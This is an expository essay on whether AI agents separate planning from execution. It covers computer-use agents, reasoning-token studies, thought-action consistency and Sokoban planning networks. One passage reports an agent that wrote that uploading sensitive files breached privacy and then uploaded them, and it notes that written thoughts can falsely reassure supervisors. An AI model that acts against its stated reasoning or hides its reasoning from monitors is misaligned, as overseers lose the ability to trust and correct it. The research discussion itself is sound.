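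The point about the training set seems right to me based on the details in the 2004 paper, which are easy to check.

Besides the coffee and tea sequences, the network learned from 267 single-step examples showing every plausible action in a given state of the kitchen. Picking up, putting down and looking at things are plausible in almost any state, so under heavy noise the network fell back on these actions and left subtasks unfinished. Botvinick and Plaut give this as one of two reasons omissions increased. The increase in omissions, one of the network's best matches to patients, therefore depends partly on examples the researchers composed.

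Cooper and Shallice and Botvinick and Plaut also continued to disagree about the role of goals in routine behaviour, and about how a system for routine action relates to one for unfamiliar situations. In 2004 Botvinick and Plaut had conceded that people sometimes use explicit goals, and suggested that planning might need an added component to forecast the results of actions. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments that favour Cooper and Shallice on flexibility. People adapted a routine to changed circumstances quite readily, and their choices were influenced by factors other than how often steps had occurred together. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, in *The Goal Circuit Model*, later combined explicit goals with learned representations of the task, which suggests that the two approaches are compatible.

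A computer-use agent that has seen thousands of address forms may handle the next one as a routine. On a site where the only way to change an address is through an open order, it has to find another route to the same subgoal. Staged behaviour there is better evidence of a separate planning level than staged behaviour on a familiar page, but no behaviour alone can prove that such a level exists.

Suppose an agent really does have two levels. A planner $P$ computes a subgoal from everything in the context, $H_t$, and an executor $E$ turns the subgoal and the current screen $o_t$ into probabilities for the next action:

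$$\pi(a_t \mid H_t) = E\big(a_t \mid P(H_t),\, o_t\big)$$

The left-hand side is a function from contexts to action probabilities. Another network could compute the same function without computing $P(H_t)$ as a separate quantity, and it would behave identically in every context, including any that an experimenter invents. A transformer keeps no separate memory between steps that could distinguish the two-level agent from the other network.

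Behaviour can make some explanations less plausible. With 20 subgoals and 50 kinds of page there are 1,000 combinations, and an agent that handles combinations it never saw in training can't be relying on a memorised list of them, so it must be reusing something. But reuse doesn't establish separation, because the coffee network reused its sugar-adding for tea without keeping it in a part of its own.

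### Giving the model the plan

Experimenters can still separate planning from execution in the task, even if they can't do so in the model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does this by supplying both the plan and the knowledge, so that any failure must be one of execution. In its synthetic task, the model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of words. On each turn it receives one or more of the words and only has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total, without deciding what to do next.

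Some arithmetic explains why length matters so much in a task this simple. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and never repairs a mistake, it completes $n$ steps without error with probability $p^n$. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

For $p = 0.99$ this is about 69 steps, and for $p = 0.999$ about 693. That improvement would hardly show up on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task ten times longer. An agent that goes wrong after 70 clicks may therefore have had a good plan and a 1% error rate per step.

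Accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, even though the steps didn't get harder, so assuming a constant $p$ was too optimistic. Part of the decline came from the model's own earlier mistakes. In tests with a chosen share of wrong answers written into the history, accuracy on a later turn was lower when that share was higher. Larger models could execute more turns, but size alone didn't remove the effect. Models that reason at length before answering were much less susceptible to it.

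This is good evidence that execution can fail when the plan is correct, so the common habit of blaming long-task failures on planning needs correcting. It also identifies a way for one bad step to lead to another that doesn't involve subgoals. A computer-use agent's context usually includes its own past actions, so a run of missed clicks might make later clicks less accurate in the same way. This would need testing, because clicking is quite different from adding up numbers.

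The experiment provides much less evidence about internal levels, because putting the plan in the input bypasses whatever the model would have used to make one. A model with a separate planner and a model without one could both fail at turn 200 for the same reason. To get a full double dissociation from behaviour alone, experimenters would also need the opposite condition, in which execution is guaranteed and only the choice of subgoals can fail. On the shopping site, for example, the agent could name an element and the scaffold could click it without error.

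### Swapping the planner or the grounder

Agents built from two models allow a more direct experiment, because an engineer can replace one model and keep the other. In MMBench-GUI, a 2025 benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, using a stronger planner with the same grounding model multiplied the success rate by about 1.15, which would raise a 20% success rate to about 23%.

It would be easy to read this as showing that planning is a minor problem and grounding the real bottleneck. Suppose, as a simplification, that a task succeeds when the planning and the grounding both succeed, and that the two are independent:

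$$S = s_{\text{plan}} \times s_{\text{ground}}$$

If planning and grounding succeed independently, replacing the planner while keeping the grounding model fixed multiplies the score by the ratio of the new planner's success rate to the old one's. A score 1.15 times the old one then means that the new planner succeeds 15% more often, however good or bad the grounding is. Finding the bottleneck also requires swapping the grounding model with the planner fixed, and even then the answer depends on how much the two grounding models differ in quality. Real agents violate the independence assumption, because a good planner can detect a missed click in the next screenshot and try again.

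OS-MAP, another benchmark of computer-use agents, compares single models with planner-plus-grounder pairs. This comparison can help a developer choose a product, but it can't isolate the effect of separating planning from grounding, because the systems usually also differ in their underlying models, size and training data. For example, a pair might score higher because its planner is a much larger model.

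Even if all the swaps were run properly and showed that grounding limits every two-model agent, that result would describe only the task and those components. Any system that changes an address needs both a sensible route and an accurate click, whether or not it is divided inside. The result of a swap also depends on the handover between the two models, which a single model lacks.

Selective training would be a closer equivalent for a single model. Developers could train one copy further only on locating elements and measure whether its choice of subgoals changes, then train a second copy only on choosing subgoals and measure whether its ability to locate elements changes. If each kind of training improved only the skill it targeted, that would suggest the model handles the two separately. However, one skill can improve without affecting the other even if both use the same mechanisms, and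 further training can alter weights anywhere in the network.

### Sorting failures by level

Another approach takes the failures that agents already produce and assigns each one to a level. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) sets out a framework for doing this with web agents, which distinguishes high-level planning, low-level execution and replanning. A high-level plan is a list of subgoals,

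$$P = [g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n]$$

and the agent has to turn each subgoal $g_i$ into a stretch of observations and actions that attempts to satisfy it:

$$\tau_i = (o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}, \ldots, o_{t+k})$$

For the address task, $P$ might be "open the address book, edit the home address, save". If the plan omits saving, high-level planning has failed. If the plan is right but the agent types the postcode into the phone field, execution has failed. If the site rejects the postcode and the agent keeps pressing "Save", it has failed to replan.

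Separating planning errors from execution errors is more useful than reporting a single success rate, because the two have different remedies. An agent that omits steps may need better examples of whole tasks, while one that types into the wrong field may need better training on screenshots. The framework works best when the agent writes down its subgoals, because an evaluator can then judge them separately from the clicks.

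Without a written list of subgoals, the evaluator has to infer them from the clicks, and some failures then fit two categories. When "Edit" and "Delete" are next to each other and the agent clicks "Delete", it may have aimed at "Edit" and missed, or it may have meant to click "Delete". The next few actions often help show which. An agent that confirms the deletion probably meant it, and one that cancels probably didn't. If the agent carries on with whatever page appears, the failure remains ambiguous.

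The coffee network shows a deeper problem with inferring parts of a mechanism from categories of failure. An evaluator using this framework would presumably call a second helping of sugar a planning failure and pouring from an unopened carton an execution failure, but both came from the same noise in the same 50 units. The evaluator would also date the sugar error to the step where the network reached for the sugar, several steps after it had lost the information. A tally of web-agent failures by level could therefore be entirely accurate about what went wrong in the tasks without showing where in the model it went wrong.

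### How far behaviour gets on the five tests

Behaviour can hint at what an agent encodes. But an agent that copies a postcode before it opens the address form may have learned only that requests of this kind begin with copying, in which case it needn't represent the later step at all.

The stability of a subgoal is easier to test from outside. Experimenters can add pop-ups, move buttons or slow the page down, and see whether the agent returns to the same subgoal. But this doesn't show whether the agent kept the subgoal or worked it out again. Deleting parts of the history would show which text the agent depends on, but it wouldn't rule out a separate planning level, because an agent that needs the user's request at every step might still use it to activate a well-defined one.

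Behavioural experiments can also produce a kind of double dissociation. Tiny buttons should make an agent's clicks less accurate without changing its choice of subgoals, and a vague request should affect its choice of subgoals but not the accuracy of its clicks. If both happen, planning and clicking depend on different inputs. However, a single mechanism would show the same pattern if tiny buttons and vague requests each deprived it of different information.

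Experimenters can partly test the direction of influence between planning and execution, because the scaffold sits between the model and the computer. They can have it send a single click to the wrong place, changing nothing else, and count how often the agent changes its subgoal and how often it retries the click. They can then compare this with what the agent does when they change the subgoal in the request. Both changes reach the model through its input, so the comparison measures how the agent responds to instructions and setbacks, and only indirectly how one internal level affects another.

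Use and the location claim are out of reach, because both need interventions inside the model.

Behaviour gives stronger evidence against a planning level than for one. If an agent abandons the address and starts browsing offers every time a banner appears, then no subgoal was constraining its clicks in those runs, regardless of what a probe might find in its internal activity. This kind of failure is easy to test for, so it makes sense to do that before examining the model's internals.

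## Plans the model writes down before it acts

Most current computer-use agents write brief reasoning before each action. If that text contains the agent's plan, researchers may not need to examine the network's internals to find it. *UI-TARS* (2025), which describes ByteDance's predecessor to UI-TARS-2, distinguishes fast, intuitive responses to an interface from deliberate reasoning, and links deliberate reasoning to the thoughts the model writes out.

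*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an action that contradicts the written plan. A phone agent built on a single model writes that it will swipe down, then generates the action with that sentence in its context, but the action moves the finger up. Scrolling down a page takes an upward swipe, which may explain the confusion. A version trained with the paper's own method swipes down.

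Cai and colleagues write the probability of a thought $z$ and an action $a$, given everything the model can see, $x$, as

$$\pi(z, a \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

The first factor looks like a planner and the second like an executor, but the second still contains $x$. GTA1's grounding model never sees the user's request, so it can't act on any detail of the request that the planner leaves out. A single model can use the request directly when it chooses an action. The thought may determine the action, or the model may derive both from the request. In the second case, the thought and action will usually agree even though neither depends much on the other.

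### Planning tokens and execution tokens

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning brings out two levels in a model's reasoning, strategic planning and procedural execution. They studied models that solve maths problems and sorted every token in the solutions into one of two classes.

To separate planning tokens from execution tokens, the researchers collected phrases of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups whose phrases appeared in the most solutions, and called the phrases in these groups "strategic grams". They reasoned that a phrase like "let's try a different approach" is useful in many solutions, whereas "add 5 to both sides" belongs to a particular problem. They count any token inside a strategic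 gram as a planning token and every other token as an execution token.

Wang and colleagues then tracked both classes during training. For execution tokens, they mainly looked at perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the text. For planning, they measured the variety of strategic grams:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is gram $g$'s share of all strategic grams. $H$, called semantic entropy in the paper, is high when the model uses many different strategic grams about equally often.

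In a typical run, the perplexity of execution tokens fell sharply and then levelled off, while the variety of strategic grams kept rising, as did accuracy and solution length. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to calculate reliably, because one slip can ruin a solution, and then improves mainly by planning better.

Not every model followed this order. Several models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two that also take images, had little or no first phase, perhaps because they could already calculate well. Llama-3.1-8B-Base went through the first phase but never reached the second, and its performance stopped improving and then declined.

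Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the causes of failed solutions. Planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors in every model they show. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base the other errors didn't fall at all, which doesn't fit well with the idea that calculation improves first. Their explanation is that better calculation can't fix a solution that uses the wrong strategy.

Their training method, HICRA (hierarchy-aware credit assignment), builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that, like Qwen-CUA's training, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage $\hat{A}$. HICRA changes the advantage for planning tokens only:

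$$\hat{A}^{\text{HICRA}} = \hat{A} + \alpha\,|\hat{A}|, \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

Planning tokens get 20% more credit than other tokens in a successful attempt and a 20% smaller penalty in a failed one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percent, from plain GRPO to HICRA on four sets of maths problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 → 73.1 | 60.0 → 65.1 | 96.2 → 97.2 | 72.7 → 72.0 |
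| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 → 31.0 | 23.8 → 27.6 | 83.0 → 89.0 | 45.8 → 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 53.0 → 54.8 | 20.3 → 21.2 |

The gains are fairly consistent for the Qwen models and mixed for Llama. It is less clear that they come from better planning, because the formula favours strategic phrases whether or not they help. Suppose half the attempts at a problem succeed, with an advantage of 0.5, and half fail, with −0.5. The planning tokens then get 0.6 and −0.4, which average 0.1 instead of zero, so a phrase that is equally common in good and bad attempts still becomes more likely. Wang and colleagues want this extra exploration, and they show that encouraging variety in all tokens works worse. But a comparison that boosted other common phrases would be more informative, since part of the benefit might come from the model writing "wait" and "let me verify" more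 often.

### What a list of phrases can show

The published list of strategic grams includes "our strategy is" and "let's try a different angle". It also includes "but", "so", "since" and "rearrange the equation", the last of which sounds like execution. Mistaking planning for execution may matter more. In one of the paper's sample solutions, the model writes "Maybe I can set" and then substitutes two new variables for sums of the old ones. The list includes "Maybe I can" but not the substitution, so the idea itself counts as execution even though the words introducing it count as planning.

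Even a perfect list would show a division in the text, not in the network. In mathematical writing, the digits after an equals sign are nearly fixed, while the next sentence can begin in many ways. A network with no internal division would presumably also be more certain about the digits, and become certain about them sooner.

Wang and colleagues describe the list as a functional proxy, not a complete inventory. To check it, they removed 30% of the phrases at random and repeated the analysis on two models. The semantic entropy curve kept its shape, and the other curves changed only slightly. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on a few phrases. It doesn't address systematic mislabelling, because a random cut leaves about the same proportion of phrases like "so" and "but". Wang and colleagues also note that semantic entropy isn't sensitive to small changes in the phrase counts,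 so that part of the check was easy to pass.

Two of the paper's other results support the division better. Most planning tokens are among the 30% of tokens about which the model is least certain, but fewer than 10% of those uncertain tokens are planning tokens, so the classification doesn't only reflect how predictable a token is. The variety of strategic phrases also rose during training, while the variety of the steps that followed each phrase stayed about the same. That looks a little like a dissociation, but the training acted on the whole network, and nobody disturbed the choice of strategy and the arithmetic separately.

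### Sentences that change the answer

Researchers can also test written reasoning by changing it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten maths problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with an average length of 144 sentences.

For each sentence $S_i$, they cut the text off just before it and let the model continue 100 times, which gave a new sentence $T_i$ and eventually a final answer $A'$. They compared these answers with the answers $A$ from continuations that kept the original sentence:

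$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes continuations in which the model wrote a very similar sentence again.

Replacing a sentence that states a plan or reconsiders an earlier step changed the answer more than replacing one that calculates or recalls facts. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, ranks calculation highest. A calculation may be essential to the answer, which would explain that ranking. But once the model has written the plan, it will probably do the calculation anyway, so replacing one calculation sentence changes little.

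One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, except that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The model starts out towards 20, the result of counting four for every digit. In sentence 13, it sets out to convert the number to decimal first, after which its chance of answering 19 rises sharply. The interruption method misses this because the model hasn't yet done the conversion at sentence 13.

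This is strong evidence that the sentences affect the answers. The text before the sentence is identical in both conditions, so the difference in the answers has to come from the sentence. But the network also computes activity at the sentence's positions, which later positions can use. That activity may carry information that the words don't express, so the difference could come from something other than what the sentence means to a reader.

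Bogdan and colleagues also examined the network's attention heads, the components that let one position in the text draw on earlier ones. Some heads concentrate on a few sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. But the attention a sentence received from them correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences (0.22 on average), and Bogdan and colleagues say that a sentence's position in the text confounds this analysis.

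Their third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much each later sentence changes. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) applied this method to another reasoning model and compared the scores with the logical links between steps in the text. The scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours. So the finding that plans affect the final answer is better supported than any detailed account of which sentence depends on which.

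All of this evidence comes from maths, where the model works from its own text for thousands of tokens. A computer-use agent gets a new screenshot after each action or short batch of actions, and the user's request stays in view, so it may depend less on its written thoughts.

### Having a skill and using it at the right moment

If choosing a step and carrying it out are separate jobs, one network should be able to choose the steps while another carries them out. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has had no reasoning training, and a "thinking model" made by training that base model to reason.

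They first looked for recurring patterns in the thinking model's activity, averaged over each sentence, and found between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step per model. For each kind, they fitted a steering vector that makes the base model take that kind of step. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the thinking model would have chosen a different next token, they used the thinking model's activity to choose which vector to apply.

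They measured how much of the gap between the two models this hybrid closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the largest base model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 69.5% before that training and 97.2% after it. The hybrid scored 95.5%, so it recovered about 94% of the gain. Across the four models of this type and three sets of problems, the hybrids recovered roughly 76% on average, with steering on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20 and 28% in the two models tested, and random steering directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

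Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning builds on a structure already present in the human-written solutions in the pretraining data.

The hybrid has two separate parts because Venhoff and colleagues built it that way. Its success shows that a few well-timed signals from one network can direct another network's skills, but not that the thinking model keeps the timing and the skills apart internally. The skills also include setting subgoals and backtracking, which most people would call planning, so the hybrid separates choosing a kind of reasoning step from carrying it out, rather than planning from acting.

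The result also depends on the training. The hybrid recovered only 11% of the gap for four other thinking models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. For QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, it recovered about 20%. Many computer-use agents are probably trained more like QwQ-32B. Qwen-CUA, for example, learned from demonstrations with rationales written by another model. Venhoff and colleagues caution that recovery could be low either because imitation installs new skills or because their vectors failed to capture existing ones.

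### Foresight as a format

A developer who wants an agent to look ahead can train it to write predictions. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model to predict in writing, before each action, what would happen and how likely its plan was to succeed. They used a small, two-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching or solves maths problems by running code.

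Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in this format. On the search tasks it followed the format 99.86% of the time, but its average score was 37.4, compared with 38.2 for a model fine-tuned without any look-ahead. They call this the "format-capability gap".

One of their examples shows this empty foresight. Asked who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder, the model predicted that it would run a search and that the results would contain the answer, and gave its plan a confidence of 100%. It also wrote that its current observation contained the final answer, which was false. That claim probably comes from the training data, because the model that wrote the look-ahead passages could see the rest of each run.

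Zhang and colleagues then moved the training on prediction to an earlier point, in three stages:

1. Mid-training, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on a very large collection of agent runs. Some of the runs contain inserted passages that describe in general terms what happened next and estimate the chance of success.
2. Fine-tuning on a few thousand runs, which teaches the model to write its predictions in a fixed format.
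3. Reinforcement learning that rewards success at the task, predicted keywords that turn up later in the run, and realistic confidence.

The reward for confidence is

$$R = I - (q - I)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated probability of success and $I$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states 90% gets 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. At 50% it gets 0.75 or −0.25, so overconfidence is expensive.

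| Training | Average search score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without look-ahead | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the look-ahead format | 37.4 |
| Mid-training on prediction, then the same format | 41.8 |
| Look-ahead format, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| All three stages | 50.6 |

The mid-training evidently helped, since the same format was worth 4.4 points more after it. The gap is small and less consistent. On the maths problems, the format alone raised the average score from 9.3 to 10.0, and in two other models it changed the search score by 0.3 points or less. The evidence that the predictions were bad is also indirect, because it consists of task scores and worked examples, not a count of how often the predictions came true. The study does show well that a model can learn to write look-ahead passages almost perfectly without getting much better at the task, so a fluent written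 plan is poor evidence that a model can look ahead.

An agent can make better predictions and still not act on them. In another example, an agent with this training had to name an organisation that *Something Wicked This Way Comes* and *Toby Tyler* have in common, which is Disney. After several failed searches, the agent gave its plan a 5% chance of success but still answered with the name of a student fraternity.

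### Whether the action follows the thought

Bogdan and colleagues cite several earlier studies as reasons not to assume that a model's written reasoning matches its internal reasoning. For computer-use agents, we can make a simpler comparison between a written thought and the action right after it.

Cai and colleagues used rules to check whether a phone agent's actions matched its stated plans, wherever the plans were specific enough to check. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they matched 83.71% and 86.39% of the time in two settings. A separate version of the agent was also trained towards the correct actions, regardless of whether its plan was right, and its actions matched its plans only 80.04% and 78.47% of the time. Yet this version completed slightly more tasks, 71 instead of 70 out of 116, and located elements on the screen more accurately. That would be hard to explain if the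 plans fully controlled the actions.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) had other models read an agent's reasoning and work out which action it implied. The agent's action was correct 73.70% of the time when it matched the implied action and 18.29% of the time when it didn't. Much of that difference is almost inevitable, because an action that departs from a correct plan will usually be wrong. In the 18.29% of mismatches where the action was correct, the reasoning apparently implied a different action, so the agent must have drawn on something besides its stated plan, though some of these cases are probably mistakes by the judging models.

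One remedy is to reward agreement between the thought and the action. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) does this with a score that falls when, for example, the thought mentions typing but the agent clicks. Cai and colleagues object that an agent can also earn this reward by writing a thought that justifies a wrong action. Their method, PACT, applies only when the thought matches a known correct action but the agent takes a different one. It removes the penalty from the tokens that state the plan and trains the model to prefer the correct action after the same thought. With PACT, agreement in the first setting was 89.74%, and the agent completed 80 of the 116 tasks.

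That improvement suggests that a correct thought is a useful guide if the model has learned to follow it, but it is weaker evidence about agents without such training. Cai and colleagues also gave the same written reasoning, which ended with tapping a "+" button in Pinterest, to two versions of the agent that started from the same model, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with PACT. The first launched the app, while the PACT version tapped the button. Because the text was identical, the difference lay in how the network used it. A more revealing test would change the subgoal in the thought, say from the delivery address to the password, and leave the request alone. If the agent still clicked through to the address form, the request rather than the written plan would be controlling its clicks.

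A mismatch between thought and action is more serious when the thought contains a warning. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running on GPT-4.1 wrote that uploading sensitive files to a public shared space would violate privacy, and then started the upload. In another run, an agent running on DeepSeek-R1 wrote only about click coordinates and keyboard shortcuts, not about whether it should do the task. Someone supervising the agents by reading these thoughts would be falsely reassured in the first case and learn nothing about the agent's aims in the second.

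Some developers are also moving part of the reasoning out of the text. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) trains agents to carry out many reasoning steps as internal vectors that they never turn into words, and to write down only a small set of key steps, for tool use and outside auditing. A step can therefore be missing from such an agent's written plan because the developers chose not to have it written down.

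## Game-playing networks whose planning has been traced

Networks that play board games write no text, so they have to keep any plan they make in their internal activity. They learn end to end, from a view of the board to a move, and researchers have traced the planning of a few of them in far more detail than that of any computer-use agent. The best-studied one has only 1.29 million parameters, few enough for people to go through every channel of its memory by hand. It learned entirely by trial and error, so it can't be imitating plans that people wrote down, as Qwen-CUA might be.

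### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The only actions are up, down, left and right. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. The standard test levels have four boxes and four targets in a playing area of eight by eight squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on such levels by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that it had no explicit simulator in which to try out moves. They called the design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Its memory has the shape of the board. Each of its three network layers has 32 channels, each channel holds a number for every square, and each update mixes a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. Before every move, the network runs through all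 three layers three times, using the same weights each time:

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board, $f$ is one run through the three layers (a "tick"), and $s_t$ is the memory the network carries into its next move.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of test levels. A large standard network, a ResNet, solved 96%, and a design built around simulating future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to handle new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think, and their network did all three. But behaviour can look organised without the mechanism an observer would guess, as it did in the coffee-making network.

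### Reading a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a DRC network. They guessed that it would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Researchers can fill in the correct values only when the level is over, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do.

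Linear probes that saw only the numbers the network stores at a square predicted that square's future far better than probes that saw the raw board. Adding the numbers from the eight surrounding squares helped little. The network therefore stores information about a square's future at that square. The comparison with the raw board guards against probes that work out the future themselves, but a linear probe that sees at most nine squares of the board is a fairly weak baseline.

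The readings for all the squares form a map of arrows, and Bush and colleagues watched it change from tick to tick. Arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In some levels, a tempting but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it. Their evidence for these patterns consists of worked examples.

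They also tested how extra time affects the plan by holding the agent still for its first five steps in 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probe readings matched what the agent later did more closely as more ticks passed. Among versions of the network saved during training, those with more readable plans also gained more from waiting. Both could simply increase with training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the improvement from tick to tick.

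To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probes' vector for "never" to its memory at squares along the short route, and a vector for a direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

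| Network layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on average, but their results varied greatly between sets, while the probe vectors worked consistently. An agent that took the long route still had to walk and push correctly to finish the level, so the intervention changed its plan without ruining its play.

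Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test by intervening on a similar network in difficult levels not designed for the experiment. Editing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count. They suggest the edits failed because each edit changed only the current square, leaving the old plan in place for the rest of the board. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

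The same probes predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, although the walls alone probably determine some of those pushes. Six extra thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network also takes extra time on its own by walking in circles before a push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

### How a path grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the network directly instead of using probes, which can mix activity that drives behaviour with activity that merely accompanies it. In 20 of the channels, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box from there in one direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The paper calls these 59 the path channels.

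Some of the path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over and then moves to a short-term channel.

The plan grows through the kernels, which are the small grids of weights that carry numbers from each square to its neighbours. Leaving out most of the details, the update for the "push a box down" channel $D$ at row $r$ (counted from the top) and column $c$ looks like this:

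$$D_{r,c} \leftarrow D_{r,c} + w_f D_{r-1,c} + w_b D_{r+1,c} + \text{turns} + \text{objects} - k R_{r,c}$$

The term with $w_f$ extends a path forwards, since a box pushed down from the square above will arrive here and may need another push down. The term with $w_b$ extends a path backwards from the target in the same way. "Turns" stands for weaker contributions from the channels for other directions, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them. "Objects" covers boxes and targets, which start paths, and walls, which contribute negative numbers. The last term subtracts the activity of competing directions at the same square, represented here by "push right", $R$. Taufeeque and colleagues call this competition winner-takes-all.

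Negative numbers also prune bad paths. When a path runs into a wall, the kernels that extended it carry the wall's negative number back along the path, square by square, until another branch becomes stronger. When the researchers made the negative numbers at one such wall positive on a 20-by-20 level, the network planned a route through the wall. Over 512 levels, the same change stopped the pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

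Their account also led to a fix. The network failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15 because its path faded with distance. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. This strongly supports the account, since a wrong description of the kernels would be unlikely to lead to such a simple fix. Four networks trained separately from other random starting points developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

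### One plan on a small board

The board below is invented, but the steps follow a similar level in the 2025 paper. A is the agent, B is a box, and T is the box's target.

```
    a b c d e
  # # # # # # #
1 # . A . . . #
2 # . B . . . #
3 # . . . . . #
4 # . . . T . #
  # # # # # # #
```

The box has to move two squares down and two squares right. Paths grow from the box and from the target, and soon two candidate paths connect them. On the left below, the arrows show pushes and the question mark shows the box's square, where "down" and "right" are both active. On the right, the network has selected "down".

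```
    a b c d e          a b c d e
2 # . ? > v . #    2 # . v . . . #
3 # . v . v . #    3 # . v . . . #
4 # . > > T . #    4 # . > > T . #
```

In the level used in the paper, both routes appeared during the first step, and the network settled on "down" during the second because the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

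The network then has to convert the box's path into steps for the agent. To push the box down from b2, the agent must move down from b1, so the agent's "down" channel copies the box's "down" channel, shifted up by one square. For the later pushes to the right, the agent must stand to the left of the box, and the extension kernels in the agent's channels add the steps that take it there. The full sequence is down, down, left, down, right, right.

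Four more channels, one per direction, pick out the move planned at the agent's current square, here "down" at b1. Another four spread this signal over the whole board, and the network's final stage turns it into an action. After the agent moves, the new view of the board cancels the arrow for the move just made.

### Whether the network compares plans

Bush and colleagues say an agent plans only if it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, and they interpret the replacement of blocked routes as such evaluation. In 2024, however, Taufeeque and colleagues found no internal estimate of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several complete plans and choose the best.

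An experiment in the 2025 paper helps explain why both descriptions could seem right. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two incomplete routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally selects short routes because they connect sooner, so the mechanism resembles a race more than a comparison of lengths. It does reject routes that run into walls, however, which is a limited form of evaluation.

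### Plan storage and move read-out

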